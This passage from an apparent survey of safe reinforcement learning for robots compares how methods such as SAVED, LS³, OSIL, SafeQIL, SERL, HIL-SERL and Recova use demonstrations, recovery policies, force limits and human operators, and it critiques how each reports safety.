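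Constrained methods without a recovery policy did better on safety than these headline factors suggest. Under constrained policy optimisation, HalfCheetah fell 17 times and the Ant 838 times, about as often as under SafeExplorer, with no recovery policy to train first. But the Ant earned less than half the reward it earned under SafeExplorer, and Go1 fell 37,364 times. At the end of training, Go1 was still falling 0.96 times per episode, against a limit of 0.05.

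On a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and kept the agent from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy before using it, by starting it from states in which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents the fall. On Walker2D, this success rate predicted how well the policy would work during the agent's training, while the reward the policy had earned in its own training did not. The test is easy to run in a simulator, but on a real robot it causes a fall each time the recovery policy fails.

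## How many demonstrations are needed, and of what kind

SAVED, LS³ and the recovery methods all start from recorded data. SAVED used 20 demonstrations for its reaching task, and LS³ used 420 for its cable task. Recording takes a person's time, and a recorded violation may break a gripper, so a user would want to record no more than necessary. On simple tasks with a known state, SAVED needs only about 20 demonstrations, even if they are very slow. An image-based method built on LS³ needed 125 on a similar task and learned nothing with fewer, until a change in how it treated failures reduced the number to 25.

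### Twenty slow demonstrations

Thananjeyan and colleagues varied SAVED's demonstrations on two of the navigation tasks, one in open space and one with a large obstacle across the direct route. With 20 demonstrations averaging about 78 steps, SAVED consistently completed the open task after 15 iterations. It completed the obstacle task only some of the time with 10 demonstrations. With 20 it did complete the task, though it learned more steadily with more.

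SAVED also worked with slow demonstrations. On the open task, every run reached a cost below 30 in fewer than ten iterations, whether its 100 demonstrations had an average cost of 78 or 118. On the obstacle task, the worst demonstrations had five times the cost of the final controller, but SAVED still learned an efficient controller in every run, with no violations.

A demonstrator who takes twice as long everywhere doubles the number of steps remaining at every state but doesn't change the order of the states, so the planner can still rank its plans.

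Slow demonstrations did cause some trouble on the obstacle task, where SAVED's value function occasionally became volatile after it had found a good controller. This may be because the value estimates needed large corrections. If a state was 100 steps from the goal in the demonstrations and is 20 steps away under the new controller, the network has to lower its estimate by 80 while the estimates for neighbouring states are also changing.

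The test doesn't fully separate quality from quantity, because slower demonstrations contain more steps. A hundred demonstrations with a cost of 118 contain about 50% more steps outside the goal than a hundred with a cost of 78. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that these extra steps are why SACfD, a model-free baseline, learned slightly faster from the slower set. The other model-free baseline, OEFD, learned at about the same speed from both. Both baselines needed hundreds of iterations with either set. Giving SACfD more demonstrations didn't change this much, and it did best with 50.

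These tasks are easy, and each setting was run only three times. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used 100 scripted trajectories per task, with a little noise added, and did not test whether fewer would be enough.

### A threshold for learning from images

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) reports a similar test with 64×64-pixel images. Its method closely follows LS³, with a task-completion reward of −1 for each step outside the goal.

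The experiments used three navigation tasks. In SimplePointBot, the agent controls its velocity and has to get around a block. It never earned any reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In Bottleneck, it has to pass through a narrow pipe between two chambers, and it never earned any reward with fewer than 50. In SimpleVelocityBot, it has to get around a block by controlling its acceleration, and it did not learn to do so reliably with any number of demonstrations.

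The third task is harder partly because the encoder received only one image at a time, so the agent couldn't see its own speed.

The figure of 125 depends on more than the task, since LS³ itself learned a very similar task from 50 successful demonstrations and 50 recordings of violations. Small differences in the demonstrations or the settings may therefore change the threshold considerably. The existence of a threshold is more interesting than its exact value. With too few demonstrations, the agent stopped attempting the task, rather than learning slowly or settling for a mediocre route.

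### How the safe set collapses

Quessy and colleagues explain the failure as a feedback loop, which works roughly as follows:

1. With few demonstrations, the first policy is not robust, so most attempts miss the goal.
2. The algorithm adds these failed attempts to its data and retrains every network on the mixture.
3. The safe-set classifier now sees many failures that pass through the states near the start, so it lowers its scores there. The value function also predicts a worse outcome.
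4. The planner finds fewer acceptable plans that lead anywhere, so the agent stays near the start.
5. Staying near the start is another failure, and the loop repeats.

After 50 updates on SimplePointBot, the safe set had practically vanished, and the agent remained where it began.

This can happen quickly. As a rough example, suppose there are 50 demonstrations and each spends five steps near the start, giving 250 recorded states from successful attempts. An agent that stays near the start for a whole attempt of 100 steps adds 100 states from a failed one, so three such attempts add more states there than all the demonstrations combined. After 25 such attempts, only one in 11 states near the start comes from a success.

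The recursive classifier described earlier gives some credit to a failed attempt if the next state has a high score. With a share p of successes and about the same score f at neighbouring states, it settles at

f = p / (1 − (1 − p)γ).

For p = 1/11, this gives 0.125 with the discount γ of 0.3 that Quessy and colleagues used, and 0.5 with a discount of 0.9. A higher γ would probably have slowed the collapse, but it would not have prevented it if the agent kept failing.

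The value function does not help the agent escape either. Quessy and colleagues discount future rewards by 0.99 per step, so the predicted return for standing still forever is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Once the network has learned this value for all states near the start, a planner that looks five steps ahead assigns the same −100 to the end of every plan.

SAVED is less affected by this problem because failed attempts don't change its safe set. Its value function still learns from them, which leaves that half of the loop in place. This difference may partly explain why SAVED worked with 20 demonstrations, although it also had the advantage of access to its position and velocity.

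### Optimistic forgetting

The remedy that Quessy and colleagues propose is to delete the failures. They call it optimistic forgetting. The algorithm looks at the agent's attempts in batches of 25. If the normalised return over a batch is below 0.5, it drops the whole batch from the data, and the networks go on training with what is left. (The published pseudocode joins the two conditions, the end of a batch and a low return, with a union sign. Taken literally, that would discard episodes much more often than the written description does.)

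With this change, the agent learned SimplePointBot from 25 demonstrations instead of 125, and its safe set grew during training. On SimpleVelocityBot, it learned to reach the goal with 125 demonstrations, so the task was possible despite the missing information about speed. Quessy and colleagues did not tune the batch size or the cut-off, and expect that tuning them would improve the results.

The method works only if the original data include some successes, since the agent falls back on them. It also judges each batch by its average, so it can discard successes. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a batch with 12 successes and 13 failures averages 0.48, and the algorithm discards the 12 successes along with the failures.

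For a safety method, the larger worry is losing the information in the failures. The same buffer trains the dynamics model, the value function, the safe set, the goal classifier and the constraint estimator. Suppose the agent clips the corner of the block in eight of its 25 attempts because it slides further than the model predicts. Those eight attempts are the best available evidence about the sliding and the corner. Once they are gone from the buffer, the networks may drift back to their old predictions, and the agent may clip the corner again.

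Quessy and colleagues report the returns for this experiment but not the number of collisions, so it is unclear how often this happens. They argue that forgetting improves the dynamics model and the constraint estimator, which could be true if the agent would otherwise never leave the start and so collect no useful data. A more careful version would delete failed attempts only from the data for the safe set and the value function, because the collapse comes from those two. It would keep failed attempts in the data for the dynamics and the constraints, since their transitions are equally valid evidence about how the world moves.

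Forgetting also makes the agent overestimate its chance of success. If it succeeds from some state in half of its attempts and the algorithm keeps mainly the good batches, the classifier will learn a success rate well above one half. This optimism is deliberate because the agent would not explore without it, but it makes the safe set a less accurate guide to how reliably the agent can finish the task.

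### Demonstrations without a demonstrator

For SimplePointBot, Quessy and colleagues produced the recordings with two scripts. One heads for a fixed point, then a second, and then the goal. The other produces the violations by driving in a random direction for 15 steps and then straight at the centre of the block. Such scripts are easy to write for a point on a plane but much harder for a robot handling cloth, so the researchers also tried to generate the data automatically.

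They used state marginal matching, an algorithm that trains one policy to perform several skills. The policy takes a skill number as an extra input. At each step, its reward is higher in states that the designer has marked as desirable, in states that the skill has rarely visited, and in states from which a second network can identify the skill being run. The last two parts encourage the skills to spread out and differ from one another. After training, the algorithm runs each skill and keeps attempts with a high enough return as successes. To collect violations, it starts the skills from random positions and keeps the attempts that hit the block.

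The experiment compared three SimplePointBot datasets that used coordinates instead of images. Each had 200 recordings, half of them successes and half violations. In the first, both halves came from the scripts. In the second, the violations came from the script and the successes from a policy trained by soft actor-critic. In the third, both halves came from the learned skills.

The scripted data worked best at first. With either of the other datasets, the agent needed more attempts to reach the goal reliably and to settle on a good route. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the successful recordings, in which the learned policies reached the goal but had trouble stopping there. As a result, the value function trained on those recordings peaked less sharply at the goal.

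The automatic data had an advantage later, after 50 attempts, when the agent that started from the learned skills had a larger safe set and a more detailed value function than the one that started from the scripts. A script repeats nearly the same path every time, so the agent learns one route well but little about the space around it. Quessy and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both good examples and varied ones. They also argue that variety makes exploration safer, but they base this on the shape of the learned functions and did not report how often each agent collided.

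This procedure is only partly unsupervised. Quessy and colleagues defined the desirable states by distance to the goal, and the skills got stuck on the block until the researchers added a penalty for collisions and a bonus for arriving. A task-completion reward is meant to avoid this kind of hand-written guidance. Training also took 4 million steps of unconstrained exploration. At ten steps per second, a real robot would need 111 hours and would collide with things throughout, so the method needs a simulator.

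It also scaled poorly, as training with 16 or 64 skills instead of four took too long to produce anything useful. On SimpleVelocityBot, it did not learn to reach the goal in a reasonable time even with four skills, although soft actor-critic could learn that task when trained for it directly.

### When only whole recordings carry a label

Recovery RL and LS³ need labels showing which states in a recording broke a constraint. These labels are easy to produce if the constraint is to avoid collisions, but harder if a surgeon watches a recording and says only that the robot was too rough.

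*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) proposes a way to learn from such verdicts. The method uses two sets of recorded trajectories, with no rewards or costs for individual steps. The first is a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which performed the task well but broke the constraints by a wide margin. The second is a large set of trajectories that also performed the task well, with few to many violations. The learner is offline, meaning it trains only on these recordings.

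OSIL first trains a cost model, a network that gives each state and action a cost between 0 and 1. It takes a five-step fragment from each set and adds up the predicted costs, with a discount. If the totals are C(N) for the non-preferred fragment and C(U) for the other one, the model's probability that the non-preferred fragment is worse is

exp C(N) / (exp C(N) + exp C(U)).

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for every pair. If an action is equally common in both sets, training raises its cost as often as it lowers it, so the cost changes little. An action that appears mostly in the non-preferred set, such as speeding past a hazard, ends up with a high cost. The model can therefore learn which steps were at fault without step labels.

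Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the large set also contains violations. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), an earlier method, averages over this noise by comparing groups of recordings. If 30% of the large set is safe, a group of ten recordings drawn from it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of containing at least one safe recording. If all the non-preferred recordings have similar costs, that group should then have a lower average cost than a group of non-preferred recordings. SafeMIL uses the learned costs to give safer recordings more weight in behaviour cloning. Its median safety score was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. It assumes that each recording is either safe or unsafe, whereas OSIL allows for degrees of safety.

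OSIL's policy minimises the usual cloning loss plus a multiple of the cost it expects to incur from the start of an attempt. The multiplier rises when the policy is more costly than the recorded actions and falls when it is less costly. The case for cloning rests on a theorem. If π is the new policy and π_U the one that produced the large set, then

return of π ≥ return of π_U − (2ε / (1 − γ)) · √D.

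Here D measures how much the two policies differ in the state where they differ most, and ε is the most that a single action can change the expected return under π. The bound is loose. With a discount γ of 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 200ε, so even a D of 0.01 allows a loss of 20ε. The algorithm also limits the average difference between the policies instead of the largest one, so the theorem explains the design but does not guarantee the result, and it does not cover safety.

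### How well OSIL works

In tests on six simulated tasks, OSIL received 50 non-preferred recordings per task. In three of the tasks, a walking or swimming robot had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot had to circle an area, visit goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

Burnwal and colleagues report that, on average across the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competing method, with a similar return. This ratio is hard to interpret because the scale puts zero at the cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. For example, if that policy has a cost of 20 and the worst possible cost is 120, two methods with costs of 25 and 34 score 0.05 and 0.14. The ratio of their scores is 2.8, although the second method's cost is only 36% higher. The more informative result is that OSIL came close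 to the reference policy, which had far more information.

Burnwal and colleagues also varied the amount of data on the circling task. OSIL gradually became less safe as they cut the non-preferred recordings from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, because the smaller sets covered fewer of the ways to go wrong. The same happened when they cut the large set from 673 recordings to 500, 200 and 100. OSIL stayed ahead of the other methods throughout and did not collapse suddenly as the LS³-style method did. It learns offline, so it can't set off such a collapse by adding its own failures to the data.

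*OSIL* compares the learned costs with the true ones in its appendices. The model recovered the total cost of a recording well on three tasks and only partly on the others. The swimming robot was one of the harder cases, and its two sets of recordings were also the most alike, with average costs of 155 and 110. The averages for the two-legged walker, one of the successes, were 616 and 125. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones hardly changed the policies on the speed-limit tasks. On the tasks with goals and buttons, the learned costs made the robot more cautious than the true ones did and reduced its reward.

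OSIL trains without a reward, but the researchers selected recordings with a high return using the benchmark's scores, which on the speed-limit tasks depend on the robot's speed. With a task-completion reward, the nearest equivalent would be a large collection of successful attempts, some of which broke a constraint. OSIL could learn from these which behaviour to avoid, but it would not learn to finish much faster than the recordings, because its cloning term keeps it close to them. Its cost model might be more useful as a component of other methods. For example, a learned cost could perhaps replace SAVED's constraint test when nobody can write one.

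### Safe examples with unstated constraints

Sometimes there are no recordings of violations, only demonstrations by an expert who avoids them without explaining how. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this case with SafeQIL, an algorithm that treats states resembling the demonstrations as probably safe and is pessimistic about the rest.

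A network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's own. Its output φ(s) is the estimated probability that state s belongs with the demonstrations. SafeQIL builds on soft actor-critic and changes how the agent learns the value of its actions in two ways:

- In an unfamiliar state, a safety reward of log φ(s) gradually replaces the task reward. This is close to 0 when φ is near 1, and −2.3 when φ is 0.1.
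- The value of an action in an unfamiliar state should not exceed the value at the most similar demonstrated state. If it does, the training loss pulls it down. If it is lower, that part of the loss is zero.

Suppose the expert walks around a flower bed, and the agent finds that cutting across it would earn a return of 20. The most similar state on the expert's path has a value of 12. SafeQIL lowers the shortcut's value towards 12, so it no longer looks better than the path. It would do the same for a shortcut across harmless grass, because the demonstrations don't show whether the expert stayed off a place because it was forbidden or because there was no need to go there.

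Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a version of this limit for the case where each state is definitely safe or definitely not. The limit may not hold in practice, where the discriminator outputs a probability. They also list the search for the most similar state as a weak point. The search uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it treats (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical.

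Forty human demonstrations were collected for each of four simulated tasks. Every method was trained three times, and its reward and safety cost were measured per episode. The unconstrained agent in the table is plain soft actor-critic.

| Task | Human: reward / cost | Unconstrained: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting goals | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circling | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 |
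| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% relative to the unconstrained agent, but it gave up much of the reward, and its final reward on the last two tasks was negative. On three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL and had no violations. A plain behaviour clone would therefore have been a useful baseline, but the comparison didn't include one. It did include two methods that try to infer the constraints explicitly. One of them beat SafeQIL on circling, with a cost of 5.5 and almost the same reward, but did badly on buttons and pushing.

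More demonstrations did not reliably help SafeQIL. On the task of visiting goals, its cost was 34 with 40 demonstrations, 30 with 80, 34 with 160 and 44 with 320, while the reward rose and fell without a clear pattern. On the pushing task, the cost was higher with 160 or 320 demonstrations than with 40. With three runs per setting, some of this is noise. The suspected cause of the rest is the demonstrator's inconsistency. The recordings came from several sessions, and a person who passes an obstacle on the left one day may pass it on the right the next, so nearly identical states come with conflicting actions. A different kind of variety helped in the SimplePointBot experiment, where the agent used the data to learn a map of the space and did not have to imitate it.

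SafeQIL also needs more than a completion signal, since the agent observes a task reward at every step. A reward of −1 per step would make unfamiliar states look slightly better than familiar ones. The agent would receive −1 in a familiar state, but in a state with φ = 0.5 it would receive the average of −1 and log 0.5, which is −0.85. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this, and the agent then gets 0 outside the goal and 1 inside it. This doesn't change the best behaviour in episodes of fixed length, but the agent would still have to find the goal with very little guidance.

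### What each kind of recording can teach

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a table, and in a slow but successful demonstration it stays 20 cm from the edge. This shows one way to reach the goal, but not whether a path 10 cm from the edge would also have been safe. Another 50 demonstrations along the same path would make the dynamics model more accurate there, but still wouldn't show whether the closer path is safe.

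An attempt that runs out of time halfway across fails without violating a constraint. Its transitions are as useful as any others for learning the dynamics, but it is poor evidence about which states are safe, because a better policy might have finished from the same place. In experiments by Quessy and colleagues, treating such attempts as evidence that the states they visited were unsafe left the safe set empty.

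A recording in which the cup falls shows where the limit is and what happens just before it. If someone labels the step at which the cup fell, a constraint classifier or a risk critic can learn from it directly, and Recovery RL did well on one block task with only about 1,000 recorded transitions. If someone labels only the recording as a whole, a method like OSIL has to compare it with many others to find the fault. The robot can't learn from either kind of label how to move back from the limit.

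Corrections, such as the ones a person recorded for SEVI by steering the robot back from near-failures, show a robot how to recover. They start in places that a competent demonstrator never visits but where a robot ends up after a mistake. But they stop before a violation occurs, so a robot trained only on corrections would not know how close it was to one.

No experiment here holds the total number of recordings fixed and varies the mix of successes and failures. The three SimplePointBot datasets came closest, but each was half successes and half violations. For a task that already has 50 similar successes, a few dozen falls and rescues would probably be more useful than another 50 successes, provided that the cup is plastic and won't break when it falls.

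## Training time and human intervention on real robots

SAVED learned to form the loop of a surgical knot in about an hour. In the 2019 simulations, its model-free competitors completed none of the navigation tasks in 100 attempts and were trained for up to 10,000. By 2024, however, model-free systems could learn to insert a memory card or route a cable from camera images within two hours, using about 20 demonstrations and a few hundred attempts. They had no stated constraints and relied instead on a controller that limits force and often on a person ready to take over.

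### Demonstrations in half of every update

SACfD, one of SAVED's baselines, puts the demonstrations into its replay buffer at the start and samples from the whole buffer. Twenty demonstrations of 60 steps give 1,200 transitions. The demonstrations make up 11% of the buffer after 100 attempts of 100 steps each, and about 1% after 1,000 attempts. If the robot has hardly ever succeeded by then, almost every update uses data that contains no successes.

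Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, fixed this by drawing half of every training batch from a separate buffer of prior data and half from the robot's own experience. Their algorithm, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), is otherwise a version of soft actor-critic. It has no pretraining and no term that rewards imitation, so slow demonstrations do not limit the policy.

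The rule was not enough by itself, because the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, also has to score untried actions. If it scores one far too high, the policy starts to choose that action more often, and temporal-difference updates spread the error to earlier states. RLPD limits these overestimates with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed overall size. The critic's output is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it can't exceed a fixed multiple of the size of the weights for any action.

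SAVED addresses the same kind of error by requiring plans to end near past successes. RLPD does not restrict where the agent goes, which helps it find better routes but does not make it safer.

RLPD also makes many updates per step of experience and trains ten critics to reduce overfitting. Ball and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation, with ten runs per task. On three robot-hand tasks with sparse rewards, RLPD beat the best earlier results even when they cut the prior data from 500 trajectories to 22 human demonstrations. With only those 22 demonstrations and no layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

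### SERL: a success classifier and a limit on force

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) packaged RLPD in *SERL* with the other things a real robot needs, including a reward, a way to reset the task and a safe controller. They tested it on three tasks with 20 demonstrations each. The robot learned to insert a connector into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31. Learning to move an object from one bin to another took 105 minutes, including the time to train a second policy to put the object back for the next attempt. The robot then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

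SERL's success rate was 10 times that of behaviour cloning trained on 100 expert demonstrations on the circuit board, 5 times on the cable and 1.7 times on the bins. A second laboratory, at the University of Washington, used the package to train a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, and it also succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. This is evidence that the results don't depend on one carefully tuned robot.

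The reward for the circuit board task came from the gripper's position, while the other two tasks used a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is done. A policy may learn to produce images that such a classifier mistakes for success, so SERL has an option to add every state the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples and retrain the classifier during policy training.

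SERL's main protection against damage is in the controller. The policy picks a target position ten times per second, and an impedance controller, running 1,000 times per second, pulls the arm towards the target like a spring with a damper. If the spring had a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 cm below a table's surface would make the arm press on the table with 100 newtons. SERL's controller prevents this by keeping the target it follows within a distance Δ of the arm. With Δ = 5 mm, the spring force can't exceed 5 newtons.

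Including the damper, the limit is

k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f,

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the controller's frequency. The second term covers the extreme case in which the position error swings from one limit to the other within a single controller step.

The controller keeps the force low by applying the 5 mm limit at each of its 100 steps per action. In free space the arm keeps up with the moving target, so it can still travel a long way, and the limit takes effect only when something blocks the arm. Limiting the policy's actions to 5 mm would also keep the force low, but it would make the arm slow everywhere.

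This needs no training data and works from the first random action. But it only limits how hard the arm pushes, so it doesn't keep the arm out of places it should avoid. For example, a robot can gently slide a glass off the table without exceeding the limit.

It is hard to say how much of the progress since SAVED is due to better algorithms, because none of the later work tested SAVED on the same tasks. The SERL paper lists earlier results on similar insertion tasks, with a warning that the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. One result is from DDPGfD, a model-free system from 2018 that learned to insert pegs and clips from 30 demonstrations in 1.5 to 2.5 hours, with success rates of 97% and 77%. So even around the time of SAVED, model-free learning didn't always need thousands of attempts.

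### HIL-SERL: a person who takes over

A successor system, HIL-SERL, adds human corrections during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for twelve tasks, several of which needed two arms. Training proceeds as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. These train the success classifier.
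2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises with RLPD and gets a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.
4. Corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of new experience, while the policy's own actions go only into the second. The operator steps in less as the policy improves.

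The classifiers were right on 95% to 99% of test images, but even small error rates add up over an attempt. If a classifier misclassified 3% of images of the unfinished task as successes, and these errors were independent, 95% of 100-step attempts would include at least one false reward. Real errors cluster in images where the task looks nearly finished, so the operators collected extra examples of these where necessary.

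The reward has no penalty per step, but discounting has a similar effect. On the memory card task, the trained policy takes 4.8 seconds (48 steps) on average, and an imitation policy trained with the same amount of human help takes 8.3 seconds (83 steps). With the task's discount of 0.97, a success after 48 steps is worth 0.23 at the start of the episode, and one after 83 steps is worth 0.08.

All twelve policies succeeded in 100 of 100 trials, while imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, though threading a timing belt over two pulleys took 6 hours. The memory card task took 32,000 steps, or at least 320 attempts, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip took 500 attempts. Both are far fewer than the 10,000 attempts in the 2019 comparison, but many more than the 50 SAVED needed to learn its loop, a simpler task without images.

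Luo and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task, never on the car dashboard task, and every time at flipping an object in a pan. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to react to small errors, as it does with the dashboard's many pins.

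### The operator as a safety mechanism

A human operator can recognise dangers that are missing from the training data. For example, an operator can tell that a robot is about to bend a connector without ever having seen it do so. The methods in the previous sections need labelled violations, a constraint test or a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate to recognise such dangers.

However, if the operator needs half a second to react, a gripper moving at 20 cm per second travels 10 cm before the operator can intervene. The force limit reacts within a millisecond, so it complements human intervention. In HIL-SERL's Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, the policy commands forces directly, so the limit on position error does not apply. Human corrections were also impractical on the Jenga task because each attempt lasted only two seconds.

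Human rescues can also raise the estimated value of the mistakes that made them necessary. Suppose the policy tilts a memory card in its slot, and the operator straightens the card and pushes it in. The classifier registers a success, and temporal-difference updates pass some of that value back to the states in which the policy was tilting the card. Luo and colleagues warn that frequent long interventions of this kind make the value function too optimistic and training unstable, and they recommend short, specific corrections. The reward also has no penalty for needing a rescue, just as Recovery RL has none for triggering the recovery policy.

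HIL-SERL measures success rate, time per task and the share of steps under human control, which fell to zero by the end of training. That share is a poor substitute for a count of violations. It rises when an operator takes over because the robot is stuck, which is harmless, and hardly changes when an operator fails to prevent a collision. A cautious operator also takes over for more steps than a relaxed one supervising the same policy.

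The computer started up after the robot had assembled it, so the motherboard on which the robot had practised still worked. This is good evidence against serious damage to those parts, but it doesn't show how often the operator or the controller prevented such damage. Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events. In their USB experiment, the version without recovery was SERL's pipeline, and it had 56 unsafe events per session.

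In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that task success and robustness are not direct evidence of safety. For example, a robot could insert the card in all 100 trials and scrape the board each time.

### Recova: repairing the scene and trying again

The same ideas now apply to vision-language-action models, which start learning a task with some skill from earlier training on large datasets. The π\*0.6 model from the first section learns from a reward of −1 per step. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses success more simply, by training the model to imitate human demonstrations and its own successful attempts and discarding the failures.

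This is close to reinforcement learning with a success reward. A policy gradient weights each attempt by its return. If the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures contribute nothing, and the remaining terms are the same as in cloning the successes. The match is only approximate because Recova keeps old data and adds human attempts. Recova also gives slow and fast successes the same weight, so its training does not favor finishing sooner.

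Recova's main addition is a separate recovery policy that takes over after something has gone wrong, for example when a ring is stuck on the tip of a peg. Recovery RL's recovery policy takes over earlier, before a predicted violation. Recova's policy tries to return the scene to a state from which the task policy can work. This is similar to SAVED's return to its safe set, except that Recova uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether the scene is ready.

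Before the robot moves, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) builds a simulated copy of the workstation from recordings. It attempts the task there, works out why attempts fail and develops recovery skills (25 for the four tasks in the experiments). The robot can therefore learn from many failures without breaking anything, as long as the copy is accurate enough.

On the real robot, the monitoring model checks every 10 seconds whether the task policy needs intervention. If objects are out of place and the recovery policy has learned a suitable skill, it runs that skill for up to 50 seconds. The monitoring model then compares the scene with the initial images, and the task policy runs again. If no learned skill fits or the recovery fails, a human operator demonstrates what to do, and the demonstration becomes training data.

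The tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking rings in order of size, and drawing and discarding a mahjong tile, each with two robot arms. Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task at each stage:

| Policy | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on robot experience | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After training on robot experience | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
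| With recovery skills switched on | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

The first improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The second is an increase from 62 to 70 successes in 80 trials, which would happen by chance about one time in ten if the recovery skills had no effect. Success rose on all four tasks, but some of the gain may come simply from the second attempt that a recovery allows.

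Recova also reduced the need for help. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection for drawing a tile, and in none of seven in the fourth round. With so few episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could be as high as 35%. In a later session, one operator supervised four stations for 14 minutes. The task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and the operator was in control for 11% of the combined station time, or about six minutes. HIL-SERL's operator watched one robot at a time, so this saves labour.

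It is less clear that the arrangement is safe. The monitor takes a median of 4.5 seconds to answer, during which the task policy keeps moving, so a problem that begins just after a check can continue for almost 15 seconds. That is fast enough to notice a fallen tile but too slow to prevent a collision. The operator can take over at any time, but has three other stations to watch. Liu and colleagues specify no forbidden states and did not count violations. Their tasks use pencils, rings and tiles, where dropping something does little harm.

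### LIBERO-Recover: failures that models can't undo

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks on which the best models now succeed almost every time. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can continue after something goes wrong. They had six models attempt 130 tasks, collected 2,178 situations in which an attempt had failed but the task was still possible, and started new attempts from those situations.

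The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. At the first, the robot only has to repeat an action, such as a missed grasp. At the second, an object has shifted and the robot must adjust. At the third, it has to put the object right before it can continue, and at the fourth, it has to clear away something that was not part of the task. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models tested, averaged 97% success on the ordinary tasks, but 48%, 26%, 14% and 5% on the four recovery levels.

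These figures slightly overstate the models' weakness, because a collection of failures contains the situations where models do worst. Even so, the drop between levels is steep, and on the largest group of tasks none of the six models succeeded at the fourth level. Models also tended to repeat the failed action, which often made the situation worse and is a safety problem when a robot is handling fragile objects.

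Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries, and adding them to OpenVLA-OFT's training raised its average on the benchmark only slightly, from 23% to 25%. Observing the scene more often also helped, as it does in model predictive control. These models output several actions after each observation, and they recovered less often as that number rose from 4 to 32.

Recorded recoveries gave only a small gain, which makes Recova's separate recovery policy look sensible, but nobody has compared the two approaches on this benchmark. In HIL-SERL, a policy trained by trial and error on the robot picked up parts again after a person forced its gripper open. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on a few tasks but did not measure how often it worked.

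### Why the figures do not give a ranking

The table lists what each robot needed and what protected it. The row for SERL's pipeline on the USB task comes from SEVI's experiments.

| System and task | Demonstrations | Training time | Success afterwards | Protection during training | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED, loop of a knot | 100, scripted | about 1 h | 20/20 | Risk limit and safe set | Yes |
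| SERL, circuit board | 20 | 20 min | 100/100 | Force limit | No |
| SERL, cable | 20 | 31 min | 100/100 | Force limit | No |
| SERL, object between bins | 20 | 105 min | 100/100 | Force limit | No |
| HIL-SERL, memory card | 20 and corrections | 1.5 h | 100/100 | Force limit and operator | No |
| HIL-SERL, car dashboard | 20 and corrections | 2 h | 100/100 | Force limit and operator | No |
| HIL-SERL, timing belt | 20 and corrections | 6 h | 100/100 | Force limit and operator | No |
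| SERL's pipeline, USB | 50 | 3 h | 71% | No recovery policy | 56 per session |
| SEVI, USB | 50 and 200 recoveries | 3 h | 83% | Recovery policy | 15 per session |
| Recova, four tasks | Not reported | Not reported | 70/80 | Monitor and operator | No |

The tasks differ in ways the table doesn't show. In HIL-SERL's memory card task, the card started up to 4 cm from its usual place in each direction, while the Jenga robot always started from the same position. SAVED learned only part of the knot-tying motion. For tasks that need grasping, HIL-SERL also learns when to open and close the gripper, using a separate critic that scores the options.

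Reported training times also differ in what they include. For SERL and HIL-SERL, they include resets, pauses and computation, but not the time spent recording demonstrations or setting up the cameras. The Jenga robot moved for 17 of its 75 minutes of training, and a person rebuilt the tower by hand. Resetting the tower faster would shorten training without changing the algorithm. Recova starts from a model that other people had trained on large datasets, and each further stage of training takes one to three hours on eight GPUs.

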